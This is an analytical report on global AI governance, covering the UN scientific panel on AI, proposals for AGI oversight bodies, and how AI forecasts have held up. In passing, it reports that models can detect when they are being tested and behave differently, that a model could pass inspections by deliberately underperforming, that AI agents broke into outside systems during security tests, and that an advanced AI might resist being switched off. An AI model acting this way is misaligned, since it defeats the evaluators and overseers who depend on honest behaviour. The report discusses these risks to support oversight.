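At a summit in New York in September 2024, UN members promised in the Pact for the Future and its declaration on future generations to make more use of foresight and long-term planning. In the Global Digital Compact, which is annexed to the pact, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on governing it. None of these documents is a treaty. The promises on AI are specific enough to check, but a government could claim to have kept the promise on foresight after holding a single workshop.

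The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, according to Onmanorama (2026). In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres described it as the first global, fully independent scientific body dedicated to closing the "AI knowledge gap". Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Its 40 members come from every region, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve as individuals rather than government representatives.

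The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The panel will produce a report every year, with shorter briefs on pressing subjects in between. Its job is to set out what scientists agree on, where they disagree and what they don't know, without telling governments what to do.

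The United States opposed the panel, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate when the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Its opposition matters because the panel cannot make companies cooperate, and American companies build many of the leading models. The panel reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

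### What the panel says about speed

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that AI progress has not slowed and may be accelerating. It cites METR's time horizons, which doubled every 6.6 months over the longer series and every 4.6 months after October 2024. It also reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months.

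Some of this evidence was already old when it was published. The highest value marked on the panel's chart of time horizons is four hours, but months earlier METR had published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The panel also wrote that AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, but by METR's 50 percent measure, they could already complete some that took more than one working day.

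The panel says little about how fast AI might improve. It describes short-, medium- and long-term stages, the last of which includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology", but gives no dates or probabilities for them. It notes that shortages of energy and good data are hampering progress, but unlike the OECD and Bengio's other team, it doesn't describe a future in which progress levels off.

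The panel is more confident that people can't measure or govern AI well enough. Training data may have included the answers to public tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Developers design most safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which the evidence may arrive too late.

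### Where the experts disagree

The scientific panel sets out disagreement most clearly in economics. Cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1 percent over ten years, while others put the rise in economic output at 5 to 7 percent. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60 percent towards zero.

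The panel also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They disagreed mostly about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress, and much less about which rate to expect. Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would therefore leave most of their disagreement about the economy unresolved.

The survey's main figure is harder to interpret because the panel describes it in two ways. In the text, the panel gives 1.2 percent a year by 2030 as the median forecast for AI's contribution to American productivity growth, but in a footnote it describes the same 1.2 percent as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, much of that growth might have happened without AI.

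Current evidence is also mixed. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. It also says that nobody yet knows how much AI increases the risk of an intentionally created pandemic.

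The panel gives much less space to disagreement about losing control of AI. It says this risk grows significantly as agents gain autonomy, but doesn't explain why some researchers consider it remote. Members had to reach only "broad consensus", and none had to endorse every sentence. This makes agreement easier, but readers can't see which claims members disputed or how many disagreed. Counting the members for and against each major conclusion would solve this problem with little extra work.

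### Can a climate panel for AI keep up?

In 2023, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and people have compared the UN's panel with it ever since. The IPCC, founded in 1988, assesses published research on climate change. Its full assessments take five to seven years, and government delegates approve the main summaries line by line. The table shows how far METR's time horizon would grow over various intervals:

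| Interval | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months, from the AI panel's first report to its next one in May 2027 | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 34 months, from the request for the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming to its publication | 29-fold | 360-fold |
| Six years, a typical IPCC assessment | 1,200-fold | 260,000-fold |

The UN's AI panel works faster than the IPCC, whose pace would be far too slow for tracking frontier models. The panel finished its first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members, and governments didn't have to approve the wording.

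A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary can't easily dispute it in later negotiations. But no government has approved the AI panel's findings, and the panel states in a disclaimer that they don't represent the views of the UN. Line-by-line approval might have produced a weaker text, but one that the United States and China would have found harder to ignore.

The two panels also have different evidence to work with. Many independent institutions measure temperatures and publish the results, but much of the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. The AI panel can't demand that evidence, and meeting more often wouldn't change this.

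How quickly a finding becomes outdated depends on its subject. The panel reports that AI serves only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages well, which will probably still be true next year. Its findings on hacking become outdated much sooner, so a yearly report can explain changes in this area but can't give timely warning of them. On a test called CyberGym, in which AI has to reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year. With help from new models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month.

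The thematic briefs could fill that gap. The panel's suggested subjects include the environment, child safety, space, courts and financial markets, but not the control of AI agents or the automation of AI research, where the evidence is changing fastest. The panel can add subjects as they arise, and it had a reason to do so within weeks of its first report, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents.

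Critics also question how much one panel should cover. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed separating a broad UN process, which would give many countries a voice, from an independent scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Roughly that arrangement now exists, with the UN's panel alongside the *International AI Safety Report*. It would work better if different people led the two, since each team could then catch the other's errors.

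The UN's panel covers topics from farming to AI toys, but the General Assembly barred it from covering military AI. It therefore can't assess autonomous weapons, although weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern in Saeri and colleagues' study.

The panel doesn't always follow its rule against prescribing policy. It calls regulating the design of AI systems, instead of moderating their content, the "most urgent governance shift required". It also names a platform based at the UN as a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk, though as a UN body it has an interest in that conclusion. At the launch, Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), but the panel's mandate prevents it from telling them what to do instead.

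## What have futures researchers proposed for artificial general intelligence?

Futures researchers have mostly proposed new international institutions to track, certify and regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The Millennium Project, a worldwide network of futures researchers, has taken this idea furthest. It collected experts' views, asked a wider group to rate possible rules, then brought its proposals to the United Nations. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, published a narrower plan in July 2026 that doesn't depend on AGI. The UN now has bodies that study and discuss AI in general, but none devoted to AGI.

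### From 55 experts to 41 rules

The Millennium Project's first study, in 2023, gathered the views of 55 AI experts on 22 questions about governing AGI. The Millennium Project (2023) told its planning committee that it had interviewed about 25 of them and documented the views of another 30. Someone who had discussed AGI on a podcast, for example, wasn't answering the project's questions, so the study shows which issues worried prominent people better than it measures how far they agreed.

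The University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* reports some drastic conclusions, including that effective governance might need extraordinary enforcement powers, potentially even military ones, and that limits on research might be necessary to gain time.

For its second study, the network drew up 41 possible rules and five models of global governance, and asked people to rate them in a Real-Time Delphi. Participants could return as often as they liked between 15 November and 31 December 2023 to read one another's comments and change their answers, whereas an ordinary Delphi study has separate rounds. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but only 229 answered anything. The network's later overview, *Global Governance of the Transition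 to Artificial General Intelligence*, says that 335 people assessed the proposals, but that figure must include more than 100 who rated nothing.

These are some of the results:

| Rule | Share of participants who scored it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the off-switch that people control | 75 percent |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74 percent |
| An AGI must respect Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60 percent |
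| Authorised outsiders may carry out unannounced inspections | 47 percent |
| A UN agency may examine an AGI's code at random | 40 percent |
| Regulators may cut off chips or electricity to serious repeat offenders | 38 percent |
| Software inside every AGI audits it continuously | 29 percent |

Participants supported rules for how an AGI should behave much more strongly than the powers needed to enforce them. But a ban on disabling the off-switch does little if no inspector can check the machine. The support for Isaac Asimov's laws is also odd. One participant pointed out that Asimov invented them as a plot device and repeatedly made fun of how badly they worked. Some participants may have rated rules more on how good they sounded than on whether they could work.

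None of the five models of global governance was a clear favourite:

| Model | Rated its effectiveness high or very high | Rated it low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups that uses narrow AI systems to help govern AGI | 51 percent | 20 percent |
| A UN AGI agency that shares the work with existing international bodies | 47 percent | 24 percent |
| An AGI that nobody owns, which emerges from the work of many developers | 45 percent | 25 percent |
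| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42 percent | 36 percent |
| A UN AI agency with a separate division for AGI | 41 percent | 26 percent |

About 180 people rated each model. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the order means little. The clearest result is the strong opposition to putting the chips under international supervision.

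### What a self-selected panel can show

For its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), the Millennium Project invited everyone "studying or working on" the future governance of AGI rather than drawing a random sample. People who think AGI is a fantasy, or that the UN is useless, had little reason to rate rules for a UN AGI agency, so the percentages can't show what AI researchers or diplomats in general believe.

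The wording also favoured a UN agency. Participants were asked in several questions what such an agency should do or require, without first being asked whether it should exist. A participant who opposed the agency could still rate the off-switch 10, and that rating would look like support for the whole scheme.

But a self-selected panel can be very good at finding ideas and objections, because an objection can be right whoever raises it. Some of this panel's comments are more useful to a treaty negotiator than the difference between 47 and 45 percent. One participant asked how a civilian agency would control AGI built by armies, since most of the questions covered only non-military systems. Another warned that compulsory registration would drive developers underground, and suggested offering early access to the best chips to those who agreed to monitoring. Others noted that inspectors can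 count warheads and landmines but would find software much harder to check.

### The argument for AGI within five years

In September 2024, 230 people signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of former assembly presidents and can only advise, then asked the project's chief executive, Jerome Glenn, to form and chair an expert panel. On dw2blog (2025), the futurist David Wood compares the council to Britain's House of Lords, although the Lords can also amend and delay laws.

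The panel's nine members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, all serving in a personal capacity. Two members had ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI and had helped to fund the Millennium Project's first study. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, and José Villalobos leads its work on a draft AI treaty.

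The panel reported in May 2025. Some news outlets treated its report as a statement by the UN itself, as in NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*.

Glenn's *Future of AGI* slides summarise the panel's case that AGI "might well" arrive within five years. The panel's reasons are that many experts extrapolate from scaling laws and expect AGI this decade, investment is about ten times that of the Manhattan Project, the leading laboratories are trying to build AGI, and experts' estimates of the time until AGI have dropped from decades to less than ten years. The introduction to UNCPGA (2025) adds that progress could speed up as researchers use the most powerful models to advance AI research.

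A scaling law relates the computation used in training to a model's error at predicting text. A simple version is

E = a × C^(−b)

where E is the error, C is the computation, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11 percent. Growth of four- to fivefold a year would multiply computation by roughly 1,000 to 3,100 in five years, and the error would fall by about 30 percent. The formula can't show whether that is enough for AGI, because it doesn't say how small the error has to be before a model can run a company or discover a drug.

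The panel also cites METR's study of time horizons, which measures ability more directly. In early 2025, the leading model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach about three months of full-time work by May 2030, when the panel's five years end. If it doubled every four months, it would exceed 25 years of work. However, the tasks tested are mostly software tasks that a computer can mark, and AGI has to handle a much wider range. The trends make AGI by 2030 a serious possibility but don't show that it is likely. The panel's wording, "might well", is stronger than "could" and hard to prove wrong.

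### Four recommendations

Glenn's panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and discuss four proposals there.

One proposal is a global AGI observatory that would track research and development and warn governments of danger. South Asia Foresight Network's *A Race Against Time* describes it as a permanent, independent body that would guide governments in real time. This proposal is the best suited to exponential growth, since a yearly report can miss several months of rapid change. But the observatory would need evidence from inside AI companies, and the panel's summary includes no power to demand it. Without that power, the observatory would mostly monitor models that companies had already released.

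An international certification system would identify best practices and check that an AGI was secure, under control, honest and aligned with human values. The Delphi participants rated a version in which a developer proves to its government that a system is safe, the government licenses it, and a UN agency certifies the government's licensing procedure. One participant compared this to aviation, where countries run their own inspections under coordinated rules. This arrangement would spare the UN from examining every product, but a country with lax inspectors could attract developers unless the agency were willing to refuse certification.

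Nobody knows how to certify an AI's values, which is the harder problem. Glenn's slides cite evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often detects when someone is testing its alignment. A system that detects a test could behave well enough to pass and then behave differently in use. A Delphi participant suggested starting with clear prohibitions on behaviours such as self-replication and advising terrorists on biological weapons. An inspector could test for these behaviours more easily than for good values, though a model could still pass by performing below its actual ability.

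A UN framework convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols to manage risks and share benefits. Countries usually agree on general principles in such a treaty and negotiate the demanding parts later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, but the 1992 climate convention's Kyoto Protocol didn't enter into force until 2005. If an AGI protocol took as long as Kyoto, AGI might arrive before it entered into force, on the panel's timetable.

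The panel's summary doesn't specify what the protocols would require. A separate proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, is more concrete. One protocol in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. It could also create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt it first.

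Finally, the panel asked for a feasibility study on a UN AGI agency. This is the most cautious of the four proposals, because a study would not commit anyone to creating the agency. Glenn compares the agency's task with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but considers AGI far more complex to manage. The comparison is weakest on inspection, because AI models are much easier to copy than nuclear material is to make. An AI agency would probably have to monitor chips and data centres rather than models, and this was the approach the Delphi participants liked least.

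### Testing and incident reports without a definition of AGI

The Strategic Foresight Group launched *The Essential Convergence* in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It starts from four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control. It claims that major powers already agree on these risks and could adopt a Global Compact to prevent the worst outcomes without creating a central regulator.

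The compact would cover models trained with about 10^26 to 10^27 calculations. Regulators can measure calculations more easily than intelligence, but the range is wide. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they would take about a year and a half to go from the bottom of the range to the top. If training also keeps getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a model that requires 10^26 calculations today would need only a tenth as many in 27 months and would fall outside the rules. The group wants countries to review the threshold as methods improve, which they would have to do often.

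Developers would test these models for dangerous abilities before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published in Forbes, calls this the strongest point of agreement, but its evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and explicitly rejected compulsory licensing. The two countries haven't agreed on much if one requires testing and the other makes it voluntary.

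The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory evaluation by the American government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, the centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Testing before release would also come too late to prevent some accidents, since the AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 did so during security tests.

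The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed incident rule would cover that case. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within about 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). The GCSP article suggests these include stolen model files, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, the failure of biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, and a significant loss of control. New York's AI law already sets a deadline of about 72 hours.

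This is one of the few proposals that work faster than AI improves, since something that doubles every four months grows by less than 2 percent in three days. But a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and "serious" needs a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

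Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes the compact's five parts: an accord on unacceptable uses, common standards for managing risks, an exchange for incident reports, an insurance facility, and a "two-key" rule under which a developer and an independent body must both approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models. The two-key rule would give testers the veto they lack in the American proposal. Insurance is less promising for the worst dangers, because insurers need past losses to set a price and none could pay for the collapse of civilisation.

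The group also wants countries that buy AI to use their leverage over the companies that sell it, even if they have no frontier developers of their own. Brazil, for example, could refuse to let hospitals or banks use a model without a safety certificate. Such a rule would protect a country from faulty products, but it wouldn't stop an engineered virus or an escaped AI from crossing its borders.

### Should foresight focus on AGI?

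Critics object that nobody agrees on what AGI is, and even the Millennium Project's own definitions differ. In the Delphi study, an AGI had to be able to edit its own code. Glenn's panel required only that it match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. By May 2026, Glenn (2026) was calling the panel's version "early AGI" in *Artificial General Intelligence* and noting that some people thought it already existed. He called AI that rewrites its own code "mid AGI" and put it two to five years away. Depending on the definition, a treaty on "AGI" could therefore cover AI that already exists or have nothing to cover for years.

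Supporters can reply by replacing the word with specific abilities that inspectors could look for. Glenn cites a test from the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut a system down once it could improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. But Glenn also warns that an unregulated "mid AGI" might be impossible to turn off, so a government that waited for all four abilities might act too late.

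The five-year estimate is also disputed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who gave human-level AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by the early 2030s and a 50 percent chance by 2047. It also mentions an Apple study in which reasoning models failed as problems became more complex. That study tested models from early 2025 or before, and the length of tasks AI can complete has since grown more than tenfold.

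A one-in-four chance would still justify some preparation, because institutions take years to build. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. The dispute over when AGI will arrive is a much better argument against early licensing than against early monitoring. If AGI came in 2047 instead of 2030, an observatory would have wasted little and might have produced useful data, but officials running a detailed licensing system could have spent years enforcing rules written for the wrong technology.

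Others fear that AGI will draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. This view is strong within the UN's scientific panel on AI. In Glenn's slides, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says its members worry much more about current harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power. He says resistance to "more hypothetical" dangers comes from ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. Its July report did mention loss of control, though briefly.

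The two sets of concerns overlap more than this dispute suggests. Glenn's panel also listed inequality and concentrated power among AGI's dangers, and many of the popular rules from the Delphi survey, such as making AI identify itself, would be just as useful for today's chatbots. Incident reports would help with both sets of concerns. But officials have limited time, and a special session on AGI would leave them less for biased hiring software or AI-generated abuse.

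The most serious obstacle is that leading states may refuse binding rules. Sceptics in the Delphi study pointed out that the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or enforce promises on greenhouse gases. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* counters that states recently agreed on treaties covering cybercrime and the oceans, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring rivals together. Neither treaty, however, requires a great power to slow down a technology it is racing to build. An agreement with few enough obligations for the United States to accept may be too weak to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

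### What the UN has taken up

Glenn noted in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025) that the General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on AI in general. The United States initiated one, on safe AI for sustainable development, and China the other, on helping countries build AI capacity. The Security Council discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The assembly has also created the scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments, which are closest to what Glenn's panel wanted. The scientific panel does part of the observatory's work, but it publishes mainly once a year and has no working group on AGI.

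The UN has not created an observatory, a certification system, a convention or an agency for AGI. Its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence included an international AI agency in its 2024 report only as a question for reflection. Glenn said in late 2025 that everything should be finished within three years, but in May 2026 he was still looking for member states to request the special session.

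The Council of Presidents adopted a declaration in September 2025 that explicitly includes AGI, according to The Millennium Project (2025). But former presidents can't call a special session, which requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of the UN's members.

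## How well has foresight about AI performed?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests, and have both overestimated and underestimated its effects by wide margins. Government scenarios usually don't include probabilities, so they can't be scored the way forecasts can. Britain's 2023 set anticipated several important developments, but all five scenarios were rewritten or replaced within three years. Showing that officials use foresight is much easier than showing that it has changed a law, a budget or a plan.

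### Forecasts with a score

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

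The test had only 15 problems. The experts had predicted about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five, so they were off by three problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article. The four leading models before it had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The experts were still wrong by nearly five years about when AI would reach 33 percent, but each additional correct answer raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

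In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the best 80 percent horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, compared with medians of 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate.

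Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the year and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast, with almost eight months left. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of December, or 12 hours if it doubled every four months.

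The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030. But a time horizon that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every seven months reaches eight hours in 17 months, by autumn 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they didn't check one answer against the other.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026, she predicted that the best AI model would have a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so even her original forecast would have been hard to score.

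### Errors in both directions

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions that 421 people made about the year ahead in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had a little experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (experts' baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
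| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider computers and advancing technology the country's biggest problem | 2 percent | about 0.6 percent |

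Two forecasts were almost exact. The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure. The survey put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, so better data would have removed only a small part of the error.

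For yes-or-no questions, analysts often use the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models in 2025. The median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three questions about one company are too few to judge anyone's skill, but this is a much weaker result than the same people achieved on test scores.

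Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's AI test scores about as accurately as respondents who expected such machines later. Accuracy on these one-year forecasts therefore doesn't show who is right about the next decade.

Older forecasts have a mixed record too. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and concludes that the researchers' timing was "just right" overall, though it notes the difficulty of deciding when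 AI has reached a milestone.

The tournament's most important forecasts, which concern catastrophes, remain unresolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, researchers still don't know whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risks.

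### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates and numbers. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superhuman during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual rate of progress with the scenario's. A result of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

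The overall result was about 0.65. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at around $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, against a predicted 85 percent. The project also judged most of the scenario's descriptions accurate, such as AI assistants that impress people in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice.

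The figure of 0.65 depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged the predictions by category to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging them individually would have given 0.75, and their median was 0.84. The project had also published an incorrect graph of time horizons. Actual progress was 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace in the model behind it.

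Some grades changed because the authors revised their view of the past. One author explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that a grade of 17 percent for AI's effect on research speed mostly reflected a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent, with 75 percent as a working figure. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the update dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for test scores in mid-2025, where progress had been slow.

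They also reported two clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a top priority by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. Their biggest error was expecting far more public concern about AI than there was, a mistake AI Digest's respondents also made.

Politics has been hard for other forecasters as well. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review by investors, grades its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Through the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial hits, it scored 75 percent on industry and 38 percent on geopolitics, though it had made only four geopolitical predictions. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit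 part of the US-China trade war within a year, which did not happen until about 2022.

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) finds a similar gap in a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, the scorecard rates three as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The eighth, that freely available models would fade, clearly failed, and it mattered to the essay's argument about competition with China. Governments need to know about such developments at least as much as next year's test scores.

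### When will AGI arrive?

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. It asks when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes conversation, a mathematics exam and an old video game. The median answer has moved a good deal:

| Date of estimate | Median date of arrival | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months |
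| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

For most of this period, the median forecast put weakly general AI about two years away. It then moved almost a year closer in three months. None of these forecasts is simply wrong, because a median leaves a 50 percent chance of a later arrival. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters placed the middle half of their probability between September 2025 and October 2029.

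In its latest estimate, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance that the system would arrive before 23 September 2026, although that date had already passed. Some forecasters may believe that such a system already exists but that nobody has run all the tests on it. Others may have stopped updating their answers.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median date for a stronger form of AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. This form must also hold up under hostile questioning and do physical work such as assembling a model car. By October 2026 the median was November 2030, so most of the change came in one early jump.

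The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts AGI 20 years later than Metaculus does. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Part of the gap with Metaculus may come from the panel's definition, which requires AGI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

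Individual forecasters have also made large revisions. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one analyst raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent, and called his guesses unstable. A government that tied its plans to one person's predicted date, or to one month's median forecast, would have to keep rewriting those plans.

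### Why scenarios can't be scored in the same way

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten will is only about 11 percent. A vaguer scenario is more likely to be true but gives planners less to work with. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, describes this trade-off and says he and his co-writers wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail.

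*AI 2027* could still be graded because it contained dates and numbers, and its timing was close to its lead author's median forecast when writing began. The British scenarios have neither probabilities nor a most likely case, and the Government Office for Science expects the real 2030 to mix elements of all five. If the economy booms while cyberattacks spread, for example, one scenario will seem right about the boom and another about the attacks.

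A better test of such a set of scenarios is whether events fell outside the range it covered. In 2030, independent reviewers could score the actual world on the same six scales and measure how far it was from the nearest scenario. The office could prepare for this now by defining the scores, for example by writing down how many firms would have to use AI, and for what, for adoption to score a 4. Without such definitions, two reviewers could disagree about almost every factor, because the scores are relative only to what the office considered plausible in 2026.

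### What Britain's 2023 scenarios caught and missed

In an annex to the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science lists what it did with each of the old scenarios:

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI no longer fails outright, and adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
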